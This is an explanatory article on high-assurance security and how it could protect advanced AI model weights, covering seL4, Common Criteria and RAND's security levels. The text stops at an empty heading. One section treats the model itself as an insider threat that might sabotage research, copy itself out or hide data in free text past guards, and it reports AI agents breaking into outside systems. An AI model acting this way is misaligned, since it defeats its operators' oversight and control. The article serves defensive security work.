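# High-assurance security for sensitive AI systems

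## What high assurance means and what needs protecting in an AI system

High-assurance security is the branch of computer security for systems whose owners need strong evidence that the protections will hold against very capable attackers. Military and intelligence agencies funded much of its early development, largely to keep information at different classification levels separate. In the last few years, researchers and AI companies have begun to ask whether it could also protect the most advanced AI models. These models are expensive to make but cheap to run, a thief can steal one by copying a file, and rival governments have good reason to want them.

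### Assurance

NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines assurance in its 2022 guide to secure systems engineering as the grounds for justified confidence that a claim about a system holds. The Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, defines it more narrowly as grounds for confidence that a product meets its stated security requirements. Under both definitions, assurance applies to particular claims about a system rather than to the system itself. Someone therefore first has to write a security policy, a short statement of what must and must not happen, such as "No copy of the model leaves this building."

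Assurance means having a good reason to rely on a system's security. Suppose two banks buy identical vaults from the same maker. The first bank simply starts using its vault. The second hires independent examiners, who compare the door with its drawings, drill a sample of the steel, look for a way in through the ventilation duct and ask who has known the combination since the vault was made. They find no significant problems. The examination doesn't make the second vault any stronger than the first, but it gives the second bank a good reason to rely on its vault, which the first bank lacks.

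Strength and assurance can also differ in the other direction, when there is strong evidence that a protection is weak. Everyone knows, for example, that a crowbar will open a locked garden shed. As NIST points out, the evidence from an examination may show that a claim is false, or it may be inconclusive. A bank that gets either result for a faulty vault is still better off than one that has the same vault and has never examined it.

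High assurance requires a precise policy, a small mechanism that enforces it, rigorous evidence that the mechanism does so, and evaluation by someone independent of the builder. The mechanism needs to be small because people have to understand it before they can vouch for it, and complexity makes every conclusion about its weaknesses less certain.

Compliance with a standard is often accepted in place of high assurance. NIST classes compliance as a form of "veneer security", its term for security functions that come without evidence that they work. It ranks assertion, which includes conformance to a standard, as the weakest way to get assurance. Testing and analysis are stronger, and structured reasoning is the strongest. In structured reasoning, engineers build the argument for the system along with the system itself, from the smallest components to the way they fit together. Even this falls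 short of certainty, because experts still have to judge the evidence. Testing has a more basic limit. Most security claims are about what a system cannot do and cannot be forced to do, and however many flaws tests reveal, they cannot show that none remain.

A clean incident record is weaker evidence than any of these. Years without a known break-in may mean that the defences held, that no capable attacker tried, or that one got in unnoticed. The last possibility is serious for AI models because copying a file leaves the original in place. An incident record also involves no search for vulnerabilities. A thorough search that finds nothing is some evidence that there are none, and how much depends on how the searcher compares with the likely attacker. NIST's guide therefore seems too strong, taken literally, when it denies that failing to find a vulnerability should raise anyone's confidence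 that it does not exist.

### The parts of an AI system

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers fix the program's structure, or architecture, in advance, then train the model by adjusting the weights over a huge body of data until it performs well. Training accounts for most of the cost. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND that much later work builds on, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. RAND put its cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words in which a model processes text. A thousand tokens is about 750 words. Weights are worth stealing because the thief gets the result of all the data, computing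 and engineering, and pays only for inference.

Accelerators, usually graphics processors or similar chips, do the arithmetic for both training and inference. Data commonly sits unencrypted in their memory during the computation, so they belong to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. "Trusted" means only that the policy depends on a component, whether or not the component deserves trust. In an ordinary AI service, the trusted computing base may include the accelerators, the host computers, their operating systems and drivers, and the software that serves the model to customers, which is a lot for an evaluator to examine. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have shrinking it as one of their aims in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft for the highest of RAND's security levels. They want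 accelerators that keep the weights safe even after an attacker has taken over the host computer.

The protection a system needs depends on its threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* defines an adversary as anyone who breaks into a system on purpose, including hobbyists and testers paid by the system's owner. The draft standard addresses much more capable adversaries, state operations that run for years on budgets of up to $1 billion.

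### The assets

Security engineers usually sort harms under three headings: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read something, integrity means nobody can alter it without authorisation, and availability means authorised users can get it when they need it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo describes much the same harms from the attacker's side as theft, malicious modification and sabotage. The RAND study, which Nevo co-wrote, covered only the theft of weights, while the draft standard covers all three headings and a longer list of assets.

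Confidentiality is the first priority for the weights. RAND calls them an AI company's crown jewels because whoever holds them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. A thief would also need computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The weights need integrity protection too, since an attacker who could alter them might change how the model behaves. Availability is the easiest of the three to provide because the company can keep spare copies, but each copy also has to be protected from theft.

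Nobody can recall stolen model weights the way a company changes a stolen password or a bank cancels a stolen card. The file works without any contact with its owner, each copy is as good as the original, and training a better model does nothing to the stolen one. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. RAND adds that once a model is public, there is no point in guarding particular copies. A stolen model loses commercial value as newer ones overtake it, but if it can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so years later. NIST's guide distinguishes preventing a loss from limiting it. Recovery is a common way to limit a loss, but it can't undo the theft of weights, so the only useful way to limit the loss is to slow or cap the theft while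 it is under way.

Research code and algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, reports that from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival who obtained the latest methods could skip years of work. Confidentiality is again the main concern, but the code's integrity also needs protecting, because a saboteur could spoil research by changing the code.

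Weights are much easier to contain than insights. A leading model's weights run to terabytes and can stay on a few guarded machines, and most people who use them have no need to read them in full. An insight may fit in a sentence. It exists in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and it can leak through a conference talk or a glance at a screen. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying and staff lapses as highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means letting fewer people and machines hold all the information, and they think it can reduce the risk substantially. That is plausible, but it falls short of high assurance in the sense above, because there is no small mechanism between a researcher's memory and the outside world that an evaluator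 could examine and certify. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the insights, so protecting the insights requires protecting the weights too.

Integrity is the main concern for inputs. An attacker who slips material into the training data can poison the model, making it worse at some task, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Confidentiality matters less for training data, much of which comes from public sources, but it may matter a lot for what customers type in. Thiergart and colleagues require an organisation to isolate outside data until automated tools and human reviewers have checked it. They also concede that no existing detection method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so an organisation can meet this requirement and still have poor grounds for believing that its data is clean.

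Outputs are an asset because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, a technique known as distillation. This is a loss of confidentiality that a company selling those answers can't fully prevent. It can restrict who receives them and how many, but it can't keep them secret and still sell them. The need for availability also limits how far anyone can isolate commercial models, which RAND assumed have to be reachable online nearly all the time. These constraints matter less in the draft standard, because its main case is a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. In that case, the integrity of the outputs matters more, since the company builds its next model on them.

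### The attackers

An outsider has no legitimate access and has to break in over the network, enter the site physically, or use a side channel, inferring secrets from physical traces such as a machine's power use or timing. An insider already has access as an employee or contractor, and may have taken the job to get it or come under pressure later. The draft standard calls for deeper background checks for more sensitive posts and two people for critical operations. It does not settle whether a private company's checks can ever be good enough without government help.

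A supplier can attack a system before it is switched on by delivering a chip or a piece of software with a built-in weakness. One definition of system assurance in NIST's *System Assurance* is justified confidence that a system is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, deliberate or accidental, introduced at any time in its life cycle. That confidence requires evidence of how each part was designed, made and delivered, as well as inspection of the finished product. Thiergart and colleagues treat outside training data like outside hardware, since either can carry an attack from earlier in the supply chain. A well-funded intelligence service could act as outsider, insider and supplier at once.

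The model itself can also be the attacker. The draft standard describes models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as "a distinct form of insider threat". It does not yet include measures aimed specifically at them, but notes that defences against states provide much of the same protection. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and officials to rank work in the field. Studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on came fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security testing or monitoring, so the ranking deserves some caution. The concern is no longer hypothetical, because AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026.

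Calling a model an attacker implies nothing about its intent, if it has any. NIST judges the seriousness of a loss without regard to its cause or anyone's intent, which is sensible here too. The loss is the same whether a spy sends the weights to a stranger's server or a model does so while carrying out a badly specified task.

Older secure systems have no close counterpart to an AI model that attacks from the inside. Their designers did plan for Trojan horses, programs that do their advertised job while quietly passing secrets out, and those defences partly carry over to AI. But a Trojan horse is separate from the secret it steals, so an operator who finds one can delete it and keep the secret. An AI model is both the secret and the possible attacker, and the operator has to run it to get any use from it. A Trojan horse's programmer also chooses its methods in advance, whereas a capable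 model can work out a new method when one fails. Inspection is less useful too, because nobody can yet reliably predict from a model's billions of weights how it will act in an untested situation. Human insiders can also adapt, but employers can check their past and count on some fear of prison, and no employee can leave the building as a file or work as thousands of copies at once.

### The system and the model's behaviour

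Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend, for example by training them not to attack. High-assurance security tries to make the system around the model enforce a policy however the model behaves. If someone talks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, the model's behaviour has failed, but its weights are as safe as before. If a malicious web page tricks an AI agent into sending out a confidential file, the model's behaviour has failed too, but there is also the security question of why the system around the agent let the file out.

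The division is useful because an engineer can state some system policies exactly. For example, an evaluator can check "at most this many bytes leave the building each day" against a particular device on a particular cable. Nobody has an equally exact version of "the model gives honest research advice". The drawback is that a secure perimeter doesn't stop some harms. A model can write subtly faulty code for its own operators using only the channel they gave it, even if every perimeter control works perfectly.

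## How conventional high-assurance systems are built and evaluated

The standard design for high-assurance systems comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, because separate machines were expensive and so was clearing every user to the highest level. But anyone who could write programs on a shared machine could write one to attack it. Anderson reported that no commercial system had an adequate defence against this, and that every known "tiger team", a group that attacks a system to test it, had succeeded.

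### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel proposed sending every access through a single checkpoint, the reference monitor. The monitor uses a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, device or program they might access. Each cell lists the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. If a clerk's program tries to open the war plans, the monitor blocks the request because the cell in the clerk's row under "war plans" is empty.

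The hardware and software that do the checking must check every access and be impossible to tamper with. They must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each program to its own region of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and the hardware suspended the check while most of the operating system was running, so some accesses went unchecked. If the operating system itself does the checking, all of it belongs to the mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse completely. Attackers had also broken into it several times, so it was not tamper-proof either.

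The study also described two kinds of evidence a certifier should ask for. The first is a proof that a model of the system, an idealised description of who may access what, is secure. The second is a demonstration that the real system matches the model and does nothing that bypasses it. Anderson thought attack tests were a poor substitute, because the results depend heavily on the attacking team's skill and a failed attack doesn't show that the system is secure.

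A reference monitor provides only part of a system's security. Anderson assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that locks and guards protect the building, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. Most later high-assurance systems rely on similar assumptions, and a sensible attacker would first check whether those assumptions hold.

### Grading the evidence

The US Department of Defense turned these ideas into grades in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, first published in 1983 and better known as the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. The grades ran from D at the bottom, through several C and B classes, to A1 at the top.

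Systems in the higher classes followed the Bell–LaPadula model, under which a program may read only information at or below its own classification level and may write only at or above it. The second rule prevents a general's programs from writing to unclassified files, which guards against Trojan horses. Without it, a malicious program that the general ran by mistake could copy secrets into a file that anyone can read.

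Even with both rules in force, two programs can sometimes communicate over a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. For example, a program with access to secrets could keep the disk busy for a second to signal a 1 and leave it idle to signal a 0. A second program, with no clearance, could read the message by timing its own disk requests.

Class A1 required the same security functions as B3, the class below it, and differed only in the evidence it demanded. The developer had to write a mathematical model of the security policy, prove the model consistent, and write a formal specification of the trusted computing base. They then had to show that the specification matched the model, by proof where the tools allowed. The argument that the code matched the specification could be informal, because at the time nobody could prove the code of a practical operating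 system correct. A1 also required a formal search for covert channels and protection against someone swapping the product on its way to the customer. Only a handful of products reached A1.

One expensive attempt was the VAX security kernel, from the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues) describes a system that let one VAX computer run several isolated virtual machines. Digital designed the hardware, microcode and software to meet A1, while letting customers keep their existing operating systems and applications. After most of a decade's work and trials with customers, the company cancelled the product in 1990, before it went on sale, mainly because it concluded that too few customers would buy it. US export controls on A1 systems made the market smaller still. The engineering seems to have been sound,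 and *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) still drew on the project for advice on keeping such systems small and checking them.

The Orange Book rated security functions and the evidence for them on a single scale, and its policy suited classified documents much better than bank cards or firewalls. The Common Criteria, which replaced it, separates functions from evidence. A security target states what a product should do, against which threats and under which assumptions. The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) records how deeply a laboratory examined those claims. EAL1 requires little more than checking that the product works as described. EAL4 is about the highest level ordinary commercial development can reach without specialist methods. EAL5 and EAL6 add partly formal design descriptions, and EAL7 requires formal ones.

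An EAL7 certificate means that an accredited laboratory, supervised by a national authority, found that one version of a product met its security target. The developer must supply a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification and a formal high-level design, with proofs that they agree. The product's internal structure must be as simple as possible, and the laboratory receives the complete source code or hardware design. The laboratory repeats all of the developer's tests and tries to break in using methods that the standard rates as "high" attack potential. That rating depends on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. The scale also has a "beyond high" grade, so even an EAL7 certificate doesn't show that a product can resist every attack a state could carry out.

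EAL7 doesn't require a proof that the code is correct. The certificate doesn't cover later versions of the product, the same version set up differently, or threats that the security target leaves out. If the target assumes that administrators are honest, for instance, the certificate doesn't cover attacks by a bribed administrator. The standard recommends EAL7 only for products with a narrow security function. Few products have reached it, and some of those are data diodes, which let data through in only one direction.

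In *vCDS*, Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues repeat two common complaints about the Common Criteria: that evaluators examine the paperwork instead of the product, and that vendors find loopholes. The first complaint is weaker at the top levels, where the laboratory tests the product extensively. The second applies at every level, because the vendor usually writes the security target. Evaluators can also miss flaws. In 2017, researchers found that a widely used family of Infineon security chips, including some certified at EAL5 and above, had for years produced weak RSA keys that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one.

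### Separation kernels and seL4

An operating system's kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, so a fault there can undermine everything else. A separation kernel does little except divide a computer into compartments and let information pass between them along permitted channels. If it works, one computer behaves like several machines joined by a few cables. An evaluator can then concentrate on the kernel and the software that handles the permitted channels, and mostly ignore the other software in the compartments.

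Two separation kernels had already been through evaluations involving formal proof before Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues published *seL4* (2009). One was a 3,000-line kernel for an embedded device, and the other was Green Hills' Integrity, certified at EAL6+. The proofs established only that each kernel keeps its compartments' data apart. Klein and colleagues wanted to prove functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification describes.

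Their kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, which leaves jobs such as networking and file storage to ordinary programs outside it. The team described it at three levels of detail. The abstract specification describes what each operation does. For scheduling, which is the choice of what runs next, it allows any task that is ready. The executable specification describes how the kernel carries out each operation. For scheduling, the kernel searches queues of tasks in order of priority. The third level is the C code.

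The proof shows that each level refines the one above, meaning that the upper level allows everything the lower level can do. To prove this, the team defined a relation *R* that matches states of the lower level with states of the upper one. They had to prove that if *R* matches a lower state *s* with an upper state *σ*, and the lower level can move from *s* to *s′*, then the upper level can move from *σ* to some state *σ′* that *R* matches with *s′*. If the two levels start in matching states, they therefore stay matched after every step. Since the C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, the C code also refines the abstract specification.

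Programs running on the kernel may do anything in this model, so the result applies to malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the assumptions hold, no program can make the kernel crash, loop forever or overflow a buffer.

Klein and colleagues reported the costs in unusual detail. The figures below are theirs, except the verified share of the C code, which comes from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4.

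| Item | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines, of which 7,500 verified |
| Assembly code | 600 lines, unverified |
| Proof, including libraries and generated parts | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |

The proof found many more defects than testing had. Student projects and a port to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. Verification uncovered another 144. Many had trivial causes, such as typos, but could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

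Klein and colleagues estimated that building a second, similar kernel and proving it correct would take eight person-years. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for EAL6, or $87 million for a kernel of seL4's size. The gap is very large, although the comparison probably understates the proof's relative cost a little, since the price of a certificate also includes documentation and outside evaluation.

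A large operating system would cost more per line to verify. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that the effort grows with roughly the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. AI-assisted proof may lower the cost, but for now the practical approach is to keep the verified part small.

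Changing verified code can also take a lot of work. In one case, Klein and colleagues added an operation that combined several existing ones. It took a day to write and less than a week to verify. In another, they changed how programs reply to messages. This affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that the proof relied on throughout the kernel. The amount of code changed is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence has to be redone.

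### What the seL4 proofs leave out

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the handling of the processor's caches and the hardware were all correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how later work removed the assumption about the compiler. An automatic tool checks that the compiled program behaves as the proof assumes the C code does, so errors introduced by the compiler no longer go unnoticed. Other proofs showed that seL4 enforces access control, and that it can be set up as a separation kernel that stops information from flowing between compartments. By then, the proofs and specifications came to 480,000 lines. According to Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, they now come to well over a million.

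Confidentiality needed its own proof because functional correctness doesn't guarantee it. The abstract specification lets the scheduler choose any ready task. A scheduler that chose task A when a secret bit was 1 and task B when it was 0 would satisfy this specification, but anyone who could see which task ran would learn the bit.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the confidentiality proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long something takes. Closing these timing channels depends partly on the processor. Sison (2026) cites earlier tests of x86 and Arm processors in which some timing channels could not be closed because the hardware had no way to clear all the traces one program leaves for the next.

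The seL4 proofs have two other gaps that matter for large computers. They apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core. And according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version accounts for the hardware that restricts which parts of memory a device can access. Network cards and AI accelerators often read and write memory directly, so a system that contains them depends on an unproved component to limit which memory they can access.

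In July 2026, one of the remaining assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw in both verified and unverified versions of seL4 on some 32-bit Arm processors. A program with enough privileges could keep an out-of-date reference to memory and request cache maintenance on that memory. The kernel didn't check whether the memory was still available, so the request crashed the system. The proof contained no mistake, because it had assumed that cache maintenance works properly.

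The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* claims that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The July flaw is consistent with this impressive record, although the count is the project's own. The same page reports "small defects" in every class of unverified code, and at least one of these has now turned out to be critical. The developers responded by auditing code that the proofs don't cover. According to the foundation's *seL4 News*, the next release fixed further issues, some reported by the AI company Anthropic.

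seL4 protects drones, some US national security systems and commercial electric cars. Heiser also mentions that DARPA, the US military research agency, invited people at a 2021 hacking conference to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. This result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the proofs, for the reasons Anderson gave in 1972.

### Guards, key stores and encryptors

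Much high-assurance engineering goes into single-purpose devices because such devices are easier to keep small. One example is the cross-domain solution, a controlled device or system that moves data between networks of different sensitivity. Daughety and colleagues describe three common arrangements. In the simplest, an operator has a separate computer for each network and carries data across by hand. In the second, a single workstation runs a separate virtual machine for each network. The third uses a data diode, typically to let data into the more secret network but not out.

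When data has to leave the more secret network, a cross-domain solution often includes a guard, a trusted program that inspects each message and blocks or edits anything that breaks the policy. For example, a guard that passes aircraft positions from a military headquarters to a civilian control centre can be set to accept only messages containing an aircraft number and two coordinates within a certain area. An evaluator can examine this rule in full, although a malicious sender could still hide a few bits in the last digits of the coordinates. Free text, which is most of what a language model produces, is much harder to check because a sender can hide a secret in the choice of words, and no complete rule exists for spotting it.

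In the United States, the defence and intelligence agencies set the standards for cross-domain solutions and test the products. The agencies are independent of the vendors whose products they test, but Daughety and colleagues rightly object that outsiders cannot check the specifications or test results.

One proposal is to build a cross-domain solution on seL4, combined with processor features that protect memory, so that it can run in a remote data centre. This would give the system a much better foundation, but the guard's own code would still need evaluating. The proposal's claim that proven trustworthiness cannot be broken is too strong, as the July 2026 crash showed.

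A hardware security module is a device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally. A bank's server, for example, sends a payment to the module and gets back a digital signature, but the key never leaves in readable form. The main standard is FIPS 140-3, which the US and Canadian governments use for cryptographic products of all kinds. Accredited laboratories do the testing, and the standard has four levels:

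- At Level 1, a module needs approved algorithms and ordinary production-grade parts, with no special physical protection. Software on a normal computer can qualify.
- Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show signs of tampering, and operators have to prove that they hold an authorised role.
- Level 3 requires operators to prove their individual identity. The module has a stronger enclosure and erases its unprotected keys if someone opens the cover.
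- Level 4 requires the module to detect an attempt to get through the enclosure from any direction and erase its keys. It must also withstand abnormal temperatures and voltages, which attackers can use to cause useful errors.

These levels mostly grade the strength of the protections. Higher levels also set stricter requirements for design documents, but a Level 4 validation requires far less formal evidence than EAL7. Each validation applies to a particular version of the hardware and software, so the maker has to go back to the laboratory after significant changes.

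Keeping a key secret doesn't prevent its misuse. An attacker who takes over a bank's server can't copy a key held in a hardware security module but can still use the module to sign fraudulent payments, so the bank also needs to limit what the server may request. In one respect, keys are easier to protect than a leading AI model's weights. A key is usually a few hundred or a few thousand bits long and is used in a few simple operations, whereas the weights are vastly larger and need many accelerators to be useful.

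Governments usually certify their own encryptors for classified communications. A network encryptor sits between a protected network and an outside line, and all traffic between them must pass through it. In the United States, the National Security Agency certifies this equipment, traditionally under the name "Type 1". The agency examines the algorithms, the design, what happens when a part fails, and whether electrical or radio emissions reveal the unencrypted data. It also controls the supply of keys and the handling of the equipment. Outsiders see little of the evidence, and a private company normally needs government sponsorship to use the equipment.

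### Five requirements

The history above suggests five requirements for a high-assurance system, though no standard lists them in quite this form. The first four add detail to the definition of high assurance, and the fifth is included because evidence goes out of date.

1. The policy is precise enough for an evaluator to tell whether any given event breaks it. "Only position reports in this format may leave" passes this test, but "nothing sensitive may leave" doesn't.

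2. A small mechanism enforces the policy, and nobody can bypass it or tamper with it. How small depends on the kind of evidence. Complete proofs of general-purpose code have so far been practical at around 10,000 lines, while testing and review can cope with more but establish less.

3. Evidence links the implementation to the policy. It should reach the code or hardware that actually runs, and it should list its assumptions so that someone can check those too.

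4. People independent of the builder evaluate the system. A machine-checked proof makes part of this easy, because anyone with the proof can run the checker again, but someone still has to judge whether the specification is the right one and whether the assumptions are true.

5. The configuration stays fixed, or someone evaluates the system again after each change. This was manageable for a device that stayed the same for years. It will probably be one of the hardest requirements for AI companies, which change their models, software and hardware all the time.

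## Security levels for AI and the draft SL5 standard

Most discussion of how well AI companies protect their models uses a scale that RAND introduced in its 2024 study of model weights. The scale grades systems by the attackers they can withstand. When the study came out, several companies had promised in published policies to strengthen security for more capable models, but outsiders had no common way to judge how much protection a given set of measures would provide.

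### RAND's scale

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The team drew on the interviews and published sources to list 38 attack vectors, techniques that could bring a thief closer to the weights. These range from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the site. The team found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable to gain full remote control of a device.

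The team also sorted attacks into five categories of operational capacity (OC) and defined a security level (SL) to match each one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these definitions in their 2026 study of algorithmic insights.

| Level | Attacking operation (OC) | Typical attackers | Claim made for a system at the matching SL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | Likely stops them |
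| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Likely stops most of them |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Likely stops them |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many foreign intelligence agencies | Likely stops most of them |
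| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | The most capable states, on their top priorities | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them |

The categories describe operations rather than organisations. RAND thought the leading cyber powers could each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The same agency might therefore run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how much it wanted what each company had.

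To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack technique was for each category of attacker. The score described the chance that a single operation could carry out the technique against an average technology company with only commonplace security. RAND then placed defences against each technique in the lowest SL whose matching attackers scored above 1. For example, eight techniques scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals can ignore them. RAND adjusted the resulting lists in further rounds of consultation, partly to add overlapping defences in case one failed.

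The scale therefore summarizes expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, especially over side channels and whether states have large stocks of unknown software flaws. RAND also warned that the scores might be too low. Many of its national security interviewees said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

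### How an SL differs from an EAL

An SL specifies the attacker a system should withstand, while an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) describes how deeply a laboratory has examined a product. A system can rate high on one scale and low on the other. For example, a company could install a data diode certified at EAL7 in an office where any visitor can plug a laptop into the protected network. The diode would still be certified, but the office would struggle to stop an amateur. Another company might install every defence the experts recommend for SL5 but never let an outsider inspect any of them. Those defences might work very well, but nobody outside the company would have good evidence that they do.

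The scales also differ in scope. An EAL certificate covers one version of one product, evaluated against a written security target, while an SL covers everything an organisation does to protect its model weights, including guards, hiring and the handling of spare copies. Most of these measures change from month to month.

NIST makes a similar distinction in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for US government systems. It advises buyers to specify the strength of a mechanism separately from the assurance they want. Strength includes resistance to tampering, bypass and direct attack. Assurance covers how the developer built the product and the evidence that it has the claimed functions and strength. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce this procurement advice in their draft SL5 standard and add many security features that AI accelerators should have. The only evidence they ask for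 in these additions is an assessment before the buyer accepts the chips.

RAND's definition of SL5 oddly combines the strongest attacker on the scale with the weakest confidence, since "could plausibly be claimed" is a weaker standard than the "likely" used at every other level. RAND was probably right to be cautious about attackers whose methods are secret. But high assurance requires justified confidence, which is much more than a plausible claim, so a system could qualify as SL5 and still fall well short of high assurance.

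RAND also published a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that a system at that level would normally have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who use benchmarks in the same way, describe theirs as estimated minimum requirements rather than a complete standard. A company that lacks many of the measures probably hasn't reached the level, but having them all doesn't guarantee that it has, because the measures might be badly built or leave a gap nobody thought of.

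### The draft standard

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of a standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The task force began work in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. The institute's web page about the project, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, states that current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5, and predicts that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches that level. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

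The draft has six named authors, led by Lisa Thiergart, and a technical group of about 100 people helped. Contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). This suggests that people with relevant experience have looked at the draft, but Thiergart and colleagues say that being listed doesn't mean endorsing everything in it. Contributing also doesn't commit a company to following the draft.

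Thiergart and colleagues assume the attacker is an OC5 operation and propose a network with no outside connections. Weight enclaves inside the network hold the most sensitive models, physical devices limit how much data can leave the enclaves, and accelerators protect the weights even from the computers that host the accelerators.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. Many SP 800-53 controls have blanks for an organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills in some of them and adds guidance. For example, one control requires organisations to use a diverse set of technologies for components they choose. The SL5 overlay applies this to the encryptors on links between sites. Each link needs at least two in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's product doesn't expose the traffic. Security staff who already work with SP 800-53 can see what SL5 would add.

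The draft SL5 standard is only a partial overlay, so a company could meet every requirement in version 0.1 and still be far from SL5. Thiergart and colleagues limited this version to measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and getting security features into chips. Chip designers have to include those features before they send the design to the factory, so a company that waited until its models were dangerous enough to need SL5 couldn't buy suitable chips for years. Most of the other measures would come from existing US government rules for high-security systems, which later versions of the draft are supposed to connect to SL5.

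### Buildings and emissions

The building rules adapt ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for handling its most sensitive information. All equipment that can reach protected information over the network must be in a "Red Zone". The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier that also muffles speech. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must be shielded and unable to open. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops others from slipping in behind them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned inside. These rules apply to offices as well as data centres, so a researcher in San Francisco who wanted to use the network would have to work in such a room.

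The draft also guards against leaks through side channels such as radio emissions and power use. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and prevention of such leaks. Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding around each Red Zone and dedicated equipment to condition its power supply, so that nobody can learn secrets from the power lines. The racks that process the most sensitive models need further shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels (a factor of ten billion in power) at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

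Experts disagree about whether companies need to go this far. In discussions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held about protecting insights, some specialists in conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, including defences against side channels, were necessary or worth the cost, but most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought they were essential against states. The intelligence specialists may have seen attacks that the others haven't, so their view deserves extra weight, though outsiders can't check their evidence. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a weaker specification for the racks would be enough. Measuring what an eavesdropper can recover from a working AI cluster would help settle the question.

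### Staff and suppliers

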